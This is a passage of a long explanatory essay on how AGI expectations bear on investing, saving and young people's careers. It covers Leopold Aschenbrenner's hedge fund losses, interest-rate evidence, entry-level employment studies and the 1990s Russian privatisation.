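Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to need far more chips, memory, data centres and electricity than anyone was building. His fund therefore invested in suppliers such as SanDisk (memory), Bloom Energy (fuel cells) and Nebius (data centres), as Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness* (2026) explains. It also shorted software companies that AI might replace, borrowing their shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less.

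Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund grew from $1.5 billion in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*) to a peak of $45 billion in assets in early July 2026 (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). That month, shares in the AI suppliers Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave, the largest holdings in its spring filing, each fell more than 35%, while shares it had shorted in software companies such as Adobe rose sharply (Faber, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*). The short positions should have protected the fund if the whole market fell. But both sides of the portfolio relied on AI suppliers doing better than software companies, so both lost money.

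Borrowing made the losses much worse. Son reports leverage of up to 400%, which usually means holding investments worth four times the investors' own money. Investors with $100 of their own and $300 of debt hold $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they lose $40 and have $60 of their own money in $360 of shares. To get back to four times their own money, they have to sell $120 of shares while prices are falling. If the shares instead fell by 25%, they would lose the entire $100. The fund lost less than this arithmetic implies, so it probably did not have that much leverage on everything it owned. It still had to sell its leveraged bets on public companies to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, at a discount.

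Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, puts the loss at $30 billion, about two thirds of the peak. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts it closer to $35 billion and calls it the largest trading loss in history.

Investors' returns depended on when they joined. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Varun puts its gain before the crash at 439%. On those figures, $100 invested in January grew to $539 by the end of June and shrank to about $189 by the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June, after newspapers had reported the fund's high returns, had $35 left three months later and would need to nearly triple it to break even.

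The fund no longer takes new money, so some outsiders have tried to copy it using the list of American shares and options that large funds must publish every quarter. The list for 30 September came out in mid-November. SharonAI, which rents out computing power, made up 28% of it, and most of the rest was options to buy Bloom Energy, Nebius, SanDisk and a fund of memory-chip companies. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“AI股神”Leopold旗下基金最新持仓公布* (2026) that all of these holdings had fallen sharply by the time the list came out.

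The filings are also easy to misread. The disclosed total fell by 92% in one quarter, from about $20 billion to $1.6 billion, but Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns that the filings omit short positions and private companies, including the fund's largest private investment, Anthropic. They also count options at the value of the shares they cover, which can be many times what the fund paid. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of the $13.68 billion total in the spring filing consisted of options that would gain if AI chip shares fell, so a follower who read the total as a sign of Aschenbrenner's optimism about chipmakers would have been mistaken.

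Other hedge funds also specialise in AI. Point72, billionaire Steven Cohen's firm, started one called Turion in 2024. Ordinary investors can buy listed funds that hold shares in AI or memory-chip companies. These funds usually involve no borrowing, but they can still fall a long way.

### Right about AI, wrong about shares

Varun quotes a New Yorker article that credits Aschenbrenner with predicting in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is more cautious. It grades eight of his major predictions, with three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade).

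A correct forecast makes money only if the share price does not already reflect it. Investors who expect rapid progress have often already bid up the price, so a company can grow quickly and still be a disappointing investment. Investors in Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet, were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but those who bought at the peak in March 2000 waited until December 2025 for the share price to recover.

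It is also hard to know which companies will keep the profits. They could go to the firms that train models, their chip suppliers or the owners of power stations, or competition could pass most of the benefit to customers. In his November letter to investors, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028 but expected Nvidia, the most obvious winner so far, to lose its advantage. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that he also expects more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 share index to end up with limited value. If he is right, even someone who owns the whole index could do badly.

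AGI could lower share prices even if profits grew. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that faster growth raises companies' future earnings but may also raise interest rates, which makes those earnings worth less today. In a standard formula, a share's price is its dividend divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the dividend's growth rate. A share with a $5 dividend growing at 2% a year is worth $100 to investors who demand a 7% return. If the dividend's growth rises to 10% but investors demand 20%, the share is worth $50.

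### How much to stake

Even an investor with good odds can lose almost everything by betting too much. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of bets to make it grow as fast as possible:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and heads doubles the stake, the gambler should bet 20% of their money (0.6 − 0.4) on each toss. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads.

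| Share of money staked on each toss | Final amount |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 |
| 20% | $749 |
| 40% | $78 |
| 60% | $0.02 |

All four gamblers had the same excellent odds and the same luck. The one who staked 60% went broke because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A 60% loss turns $100 into $40, and a 60% gain then raises that to only $64. Yet this gambler's average result across all possible sequences of tosses is more than $8 million. Nearly all of that average comes from a tiny number of extraordinarily lucky people, who are the ones magazines profile.

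If the true chance of heads is 52%, the right stake is only 4%, and an overconfident gambler who keeps betting 20% will gradually lose money. A gambler can check the odds by tossing the coin a few hundred times, but nobody can do that with AGI, so it makes sense to stake less than the formula suggests.

For shares, a similar rule gives the fraction of savings to invest as the expected return above a safe bond divided by the square of the share's volatility, a measure of how much its returns vary. If an AI share is expected to beat bonds by 10 percentage points a year and has a volatility of 60%, the investor should put about 28% of their savings into it. To justify holding four times their savings in that share, they would have to expect it to beat bonds by 144 percentage points a year.

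Investing with unusual risk makes most sense for someone who cares only about getting very rich. A person with $20,000 who believes that nothing under $1 million will matter after AGI might reasonably accept long odds. But most people would also need their savings to pay the rent if they lost their jobs, so their first $20,000 is probably worth more to them than the next $20,000. Aschenbrenner now invests more cautiously. His fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and he told investors to expect "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

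### What interest rates say about AGI

If AGI were clearly coming soon, other investors should be acting on it too. Chow and colleagues look for signs of this in real interest rates, the rates that lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. Both the best and the worst forecasts about AI should therefore push real rates up. A common version of the theory, the Ramsey rule, is:

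r = ρ + γg

The real interest rate, r, depends on people's impatience and risk of dying (ρ), how fast they expect their spending to grow (g), and how quickly extra spending loses value to them as they get richer (γ). If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, gives 31%.

Past data offer some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates on long-term bonds tended to come before faster economic growth. But these countries' economies move together and inflation-linked bonds are fairly new, so there are few independent cases, and none involved growth near 30%.

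Real rates are high by recent standards. The American 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, Halperin said in Beckworth's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called that the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what we would see if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe. The 30-year rate had passed 3% by August, and the 10-year rate was 2.95% in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

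The rise in bond yields also has more ordinary causes. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP (金融界, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*, 2026). The companies are borrowing because they expect AI to be profitable, but that doesn't mean savers expect explosive economic growth.

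Today's low interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years, but they are compatible with a chance large enough to worry about. At a real rate of 3%, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs about 41 cents today. Suppose investors come to see a 20% chance that the dollar will be useless to them, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. They would pay about 20% less for the bond, which would raise its annual return only to about 3.8%. A 50% chance would raise it to about 5.4%, and a 90% chance to about 11%.

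The theory also assumes that savers will share in the growth. People who fear a permanent underclass expect the opposite, so they save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this race. In the model, AI takes over all human work, and each household receives a share of AI's earnings that depends on how much capital it owns when that happens. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share. Every household therefore saves more to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds, and all are worse off because they cut their spending without gaining a larger share.

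Interest rates in this model rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Extra saving usually lowers rates, but here capital, unlike bonds, brings a claim on AI labour, so bonds have to pay much more to attract buyers. Real rates of 3% suggest that no such race has spread through the whole economy, even if one is under way in San Francisco.

A later model by Maresca gives the opposite result. Its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy where growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI enriches shareholders, but the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend later, so they are eager to save.

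Recent evidence fits this second model better than the original theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier. Investors may have expected AI to leave most people poorer, thought that disaster had become less likely, or expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data cannot separate these explanations, but they suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI progress, and that a sharp rise in interest rates could be the wrong signal to wait for before taking AGI seriously.

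### Whether to save more or stop saving

Some people have already changed their savings plans because of AI, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he did not put money into his pension account because he did not expect the world to be around. If that expectation is wrong, a 30-year-old who skips $500 a month in savings for ten years would have about $250,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% annual return after inflation.

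Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post that set out an early version of Chow and colleagues' argument, debated whether people who expect AGI soon should borrow at low rates. Someone with a 30-year fixed-rate loan does well if AGI makes them rich, because the repayments become trivial, and never has to repay it if everyone dies. But if they lose their job to AGI and only other people get rich, they will have a debt and no wages. Borrowing therefore leaves people worse off in the outcome that those who fear the underclass want to insure against, unless they invest the money and the investment pays off.

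The value of saving an extra dollar depends heavily on which future someone expects. Suppose a dollar in ordinary savings is worth nothing after an AI takeover, 10 cents if governments share the gains generously, $5 if wealth positions lock in without sharing, and its normal $1 if AGI comes late. A dollar in AI shares might be worth $7 under lock-in but only 40 cents if AGI comes late, because share prices would probably fall. These values and the probabilities in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

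| What the person expects | Takeover | Generous sharing | Lock-in without sharing | AGI late | Value of $1 in ordinary savings | Value of $1 in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change soon | 5% | 10% | 5% | 80% | $1.06 | $0.68 |
| A permanent underclass | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | $2.32 | $2.94 |
| Misaligned AI | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | $0.52 | $0.47 |
| Shared abundance | 10% | 60% | 5% | 25% | $0.56 | $0.51 |

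If the value is above $1, the person should save more than they otherwise would, and if it is below $1, less. Three of these four people expect AGI early, but only one has a reason to race. Someone who is sure that AGI is two years away would still do better to spend the money now if they expect either a takeover or generous sharing.

The assumption that a dollar would be worth $5 under lock-in matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 20% and of generous sharing at 40%. They should save more than usual if the chance of lock-in is above 14%. But if a dollar would be worth only $2 under lock-in, that chance would have to be above 56%, and the other two outcomes leave at most 40%. A small investor's decision therefore depends partly on whether their savings would protect them in a locked-in world or still leave them far too poor to live on what they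 owned.

Valuing every dollar equally also ignores the difference between emergency savings and a large fortune. For someone with less than six months' rent saved, building up that amount is sensible under almost any of these forecasts, except one that gives a very high chance of imminent catastrophe. Putting a whole pension into AI shares, or borrowing to buy them, depends on being right about AGI, the shares, the timing and the legal protection of the owner's rights.

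## Whether young people are already losing their way up

Most people in their early twenties have little to invest, so they depend on a first job and the promotions that follow. If AI were already closing that route, employers would be hiring fewer beginners for work AI can do. American payroll records show this happening in some occupations. Unemployment figures for new graduates show no matching rise, and economists disagree about how much of the fall in hiring AI has caused.

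### A gap in the payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used anonymous records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

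Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. News reports often give 13% or 16%, which come from earlier versions of the study that used a different calculation.

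The number of older workers, aged 35 to 49, in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Young people who already had these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, but employers hired fewer new young workers. Base pay changed little, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its Claude models to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude, and held up better where users ask it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, but not what people learn over years on the job.

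The 19% gap mostly reflects a change in where young people work, rather than mass unemployment. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026 the figures were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. Each person who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one widens the gap by making one group smaller and the other larger. That person still earns a wage, but a graduate who hoped to write software and ends up working in a warehouse may have lost the chance of a career in software.

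### Why other studies find so little

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption across the whole economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either. The researchers said their method would detect large disruption but might miss a small disruption that was just beginning.

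The Stanford and Yale results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them had exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to about 1% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national totals.

The newest test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. It covered people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying, and used the government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing summer with spring would wrongly suggest that their prospects had worsened. Their unemployment also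 showed no significant rise compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. The survey reaches few people this young, so it could miss a modest increase.

However, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed in June, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

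ADP's customers may also be unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The results differed in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The fall in young people's office work therefore looks real, but the 19% gap does not appear to hold across the whole country.

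Economists who accept that hiring fell still disagree about the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They blame rising interest rates. David Deming of Harvard also says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT, but he told NPR that remote work was the more likely cause, because beginners are harder to train when they work from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence for his explanation in 2026.

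Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for how strongly each occupation depends on interest rates, how often it allows remote work and how many of its workers have degrees. The table shows how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It uses data from firms with records going back to 2018.

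| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Only adjusting for education makes a large difference, and that difference is hard to interpret. The lower figure is closer to AI's real effect if recent graduates struggle because the pandemic disrupted their studies, but it understates that effect if they struggle because AI can do what colleges taught them.

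The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed jobs boomed in 2020, gaining 13 points on the least exposed ones, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 or so only reversed the boom, but the other 17 came afterward, and the gap kept growing after interest rates had stopped rising. Higher interest rates may have started the decline, but they are a poor explanation for all of it.

Results also depend on how researchers define exposure. Some rate what AI could do in each job, while others measure how much people use it. Several clerical occupations score high on potential and low on use, so they can be classed as more exposed in one study and less exposed in another.

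Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks that if AI is replacing entry-level workers, companies that rely heavily on it should be hiring fewer of them. He pointed NPR to a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial technology company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But a fast-growing company can afford both AI and recruits, and it may take customers from competitors that then stop hiring. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) adds that firms may change their hiring plans before they use any AI, which a comparison of users with non-users would miss.

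*AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites studies from Denmark and Australia that have so far found little sign of AI reducing entry-level work. American payroll data could miss some early losses abroad, however. Sun told Truex that a contact had heard chief executives say they were replacing overseas contract workers first, to avoid a backlash at home. This account is second-hand, and nobody would confirm it on the record.

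### What young people expect

Young people are more certain than economists that AI is to blame. In Harvard's Youth Poll of November 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, cited by NPR, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May, told NPR she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers. She suspects AI is part of the reason. An applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether the cause was AI, remote work or a hiring freeze, so these surveys are better evidence of how young people feel than of what employers are doing.

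Mathematics gives an early look at how people react when AI becomes very good at the work they trained for. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70% of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems.

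Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, overstates the result by treating it as the sign of a dying field. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. The survey also began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about their own work in the near future.

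Jobs seem to be a large part of the worry. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected more difficulty finding an academic post. DeepTech says that more than three quarters had lost motivation for research, so one of the two may have mislabelled the same answer. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that people will still be needed to understand and explain what machines prove, and that universities should consider talks and discussion as well as papers when hiring. That might help a good student whose theorem a machine has just proved, but it leaves open how many posts universities will pay for.

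Among these mathematicians, more than half of those who use AI in their research dislike using it, yet over 60% pay for it themselves, DeepTech reports. About 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month, which would be 6% of a $40,000 stipend. DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If everyone buys the same tool, they will all publish more and still compete for the same number of jobs.

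### Giving up, joining in or looking for safety

Some young people conclude that studying and saving are pointless. Sun calls this "Zoomer nihilism", a feeling that the system is rigged and nobody is coming to help, so one might as well bet on sports or cryptocurrency. Sun traces it to distrust of governments and companies and to growing up with Donald Trump in politics. Sun is describing a generation in sweeping terms, not measuring how common the feeling is.

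College enrolment gives little sign that many students have given up. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) counted 18.6 million American students in spring 2026, 1% more than a year before. Its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) showed undergraduate numbers rising another 0.6% in the autumn, though they fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds and 0.8% among those aged 21 to 24. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) found that people's opinion of college had worsened much more than their willingness to attend. Steady enrolment does not prove that students are hopeful, because people often stay in education when jobs are scarce.

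Stories about students who leave university to start AI companies, such as Kadadi's, are anecdotes. Enrolment totals can't confirm them, because the totals don't record why students left. The accounts of distress are anecdotes too. Jacqueline Kline, who has a master's degree in communications and has applied for more than 500 jobs, told NPR it was hard to do everything she could and feel "like that's not enough". To show that fear of AI was harming young people's mental health, researchers would have to separate its effects from the ordinary strain of unemployment.

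Whether a student should leave university early depends on how much of the degree remains. Suppose each year of study costs $45,000 in fees and lost wages, and the finished degree adds $20,000 a year to the student's pay until AI makes it worthless. A student with one year left is better off finishing unless the chance of AI making the degree worthless is above about 31% a year, or roughly two in three within three years. For a student starting a four-year degree, the threshold is about 9% a year. A new student who expects AGI soon therefore has a reasonable case for choosing a cheaper or shorter course, while a final-year student would need to be much more confident that it is coming soon to justify leaving. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of studying and assumes a dollar is equally valuable before and after AGI.

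Other young people respond by rushing into AI firms and start-ups, though the evidence for this is mostly Sun's interviews and the competition for jobs at companies such as Anthropic. But enrolment in computer and information science, the usual training for such work, fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the Clearinghouse. The decline makes sense if students have noticed that AI firms pay a few people enormous sums while other employers hire fewer junior programmers.

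The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also attributes this year's changes in enrolment partly to the cost of college and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. The loan limits may have discouraged some master's students, but they cannot explain why undergraduates are avoiding computing in particular.

As computing courses lost students, enrolment in health courses rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges, 4.3% at two-year colleges and 2% among graduate students. This is the best evidence that young people are moving towards work they think is safe from AI, but the Clearinghouse published only totals, which do not show whether students who would have chosen computing are choosing health instead. Health care also attracts students for reasons unrelated to AI, such as demand from an ageing population.

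### Whether education will still lead to wealth

The strongest case that education will stop paying starts from how people get rich today. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) describes a class that Milanović calls "homoploutic", whose members are in the top tenth for income from work, for income from capital and overall. About 3% of Americans qualify, and the share has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%, because most of the rich there live on income from capital, and most well-paid doctors and lawyers own too little to qualify.

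According to the essay's subtitle, AI "is coming for the meritocracy". The Italian magazine Internazionale reprinted the essay as *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) and summarises its thesis as the end of a forty-year balance in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income.

If that balance ends, a degree will do much less to help people join the owning class. Someone who earns $150,000 a year and invests a fifth of it at a 5% return has about $1.4 million after 25 years. If AI reduces the salary to $60,000 and the worker can save only a tenth, the total is under $300,000. An heir who starts with $1 million and adds nothing has $3.4 million in either case, so the pay cut reduces the worker's wealth from about two fifths of the heir's to less than a tenth. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) similarly argue in *AI Lays Bare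 the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education* that governments promised security to people who kept gaining qualifications, and that this promise is failing.

Milanović and Gilman's own figures suggest that the system now under threat was already a narrow way up. The homoploutic class grew while, according to research they cite, mobility between generations fell. Parents in this class, who have both high salaries and large investments, can pay for good schools and then leave their children money. Losing this system would hurt ambitious students from poor families, but it would also make an expensive education a less reliable way for rich parents to pass on their position.

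Leigh offers evidence that AI can help people without an elite education. When more than 5,000 customer-support agents got an AI assistant, their productivity rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among the less experienced and less skilled. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience without it. In a separate randomised experiment, AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. The pay advantage of a degree may therefore shrink because people without one can do more, which is very different from both groups becoming useless.

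But higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay, and an employer whose beginners work 30% faster may hire fewer of them. Leigh also expects the largest gains to go to the owners of capital. His evidence answers the claim that only the highly educated can benefit from AI well, but it does less to answer the fear that workers will no longer be able to save enough from their wages to become owners themselves.

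### A hard start or a permanent loss

The data so far support the milder conclusion that beginners in some office jobs are having a hard time and that AI is probably part of the reason. They cannot yet show a permanent loss of mobility, which takes decades to measure. *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that movement between classes in the United States stayed broadly stable for people born between 1945 and 1990, although it declined for those from the top and bottom classes. The youngest people in the study were already about 32 when ChatGPT came out.

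Despite that stability, the way people rise has changed, which could make AI more damaging. For much of the last century, many people rose because professional jobs were replacing factory jobs. UChicago Harris' *Has class mobility in America really changed?* explains that this shift has slowed and that more movement now comes from competition for existing positions. If AI reduces the number of professional jobs, more young people will be able to rise only by taking a place that someone else would have had.

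People who start work in a bad job market usually recover. The economists Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and caught up within ten years. But recessions end, and AI may keep improving. Whether beginners who miss their first job now can catch up depends largely on whether AI learns the practical knowledge that protects experienced workers. If it does, the jobs those beginners would have moved up to will be gone too. If it doesn't, companies that have stopped training beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff and have to start training again.

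Within a few years, the payroll data may show whether young people are suffering a lasting loss or only a delay, as those who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out get older. They are now 26 to 29. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown about 5 points less than in the least exposed, a difference within the margin of error. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the difference is 7 points, which is outside the margin of error. Many of these people found their first jobs before hiring slowed, so those who left college in 2024 or later will be a better test. If the gap follows them into their thirties, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting loss than anything available now. If 22- to 25-year-olds continue to lag but catch up as they get older, young people are starting later but still moving up.

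## Whether past windows for getting rich fixed wealth for generations

Payroll data can show within a few years whether today's new workers catch up, but a permanent underclass would have to last for generations. Some earlier scrambles for wealth happened long enough ago to check whether their effects lasted that long. The one most like the race before AGI took place in Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave up most of its property within about four years.

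### A voucher for every Russian

By 1991 the managers of Soviet factories were already moving profits and equipment into their own private firms, according to Lieberman and Nellis (1995) in *Russia*, a World Bank collection on the reforms. The government wanted to privatise before the managers took the rest, and to have the public on its side. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher from the state savings bank for 25 roubles, or about five US cents. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, which *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* in The Irish Times puts at about $25. Within four months, 95% of Russians had collected theirs.

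People could use a voucher to buy shares in their own employer, bid for another company's shares at auction, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. But before each public auction, a company's staff voted on how many shares to buy for themselves, and more than 70% of companies chose an option that let workers and managers buy 51% of the shares. They paid 1.7 times the company's July 1992 book value, in a year when prices rose by more than 1,000%, and managers strongly influenced the valuation.

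Companies then had to offer at least 29% of their shares at voucher auctions, while local authorities often kept the other 20%. People who did not work for a valuable company, such as teachers and doctors, who had no company to buy, therefore had to compete with the rest of the country for less than a third of the shares in one.

Pooling vouchers in funds did not help much. About 500 funds gathered 23% of all vouchers but obtained only 5.7% of the ownership in privatised companies, because shares cost far more at open auctions than in the closed sales to insiders (*Voucher Privatization Funds*). Some funds bought blocks of shares and resold them at a profit to the companies' own managers. Others collapsed, and their directors disappeared with the money.

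In June 1994, the programme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which about 46% of people had invested their vouchers, 30% had sold them, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. The American broadcaster GPB describes future oligarchs travelling around the country to buy up as many vouchers as they could. Selling could be reasonable, because inflation had destroyed most people's savings and the voucher's price was erratic, falling from nearly 50,000 roubles in March 1994 to 20,000 by 1 June (The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*).

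Russia's privatisation programme had been popular at first. In 1993, *Privatizing Russia*, by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, reported that more than 60% of Russians supported it. A year later, about 40 million people owned shares, but The Moscow Times wrote that Russians widely considered the programme a failure. The newspaper thought that verdict premature.

The ban on selling that Growiec and colleagues recommend would have stopped some poor people from selling their vouchers too cheaply, but it would not have affected the closed sales, through which insiders got their majorities.

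Russians did better out of their homes than their vouchers. Tenants could take ownership of their flats for free, and many waited until the late 1990s or later. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that private housing grew from less than 50% of annual national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015, which made it the largest part of the country's private wealth. A family could live in its flat whatever the market price was, whereas a voucher was useful only to someone who could judge companies and afford to wait.

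### The auctions of 1995 and 1996

By 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money, and parliament had forbidden it to sell its shares in oil companies. A banker, Vladimir Potanin, proposed a way round the ban that became known as loans for shares. Selected businessmen would lend the government about $800 million in total and hold its shares in 12 companies as security. If it had not repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government did not repay, and most of the lenders sold the shares to themselves.

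The loans-for-shares auctions were rigged. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes how the oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport was closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. In other auctions, organisers disqualified rivals who had offered tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans for Buddies* said at the time that taking part required being close to the people who ran the state.

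Treisman accepts all this but thinks the auctions explain little of Russia's inequality. The auctioned shares made up only 8 to 10% of the value of a very small stock market. And the largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers buying stakes in companies they already ran, not to the outsiders whom Russians called oligarchs.

| Company | Winner | Stake | Price paid | Market value, October 1995 | Discount |
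|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $160m | $291m | 45% |
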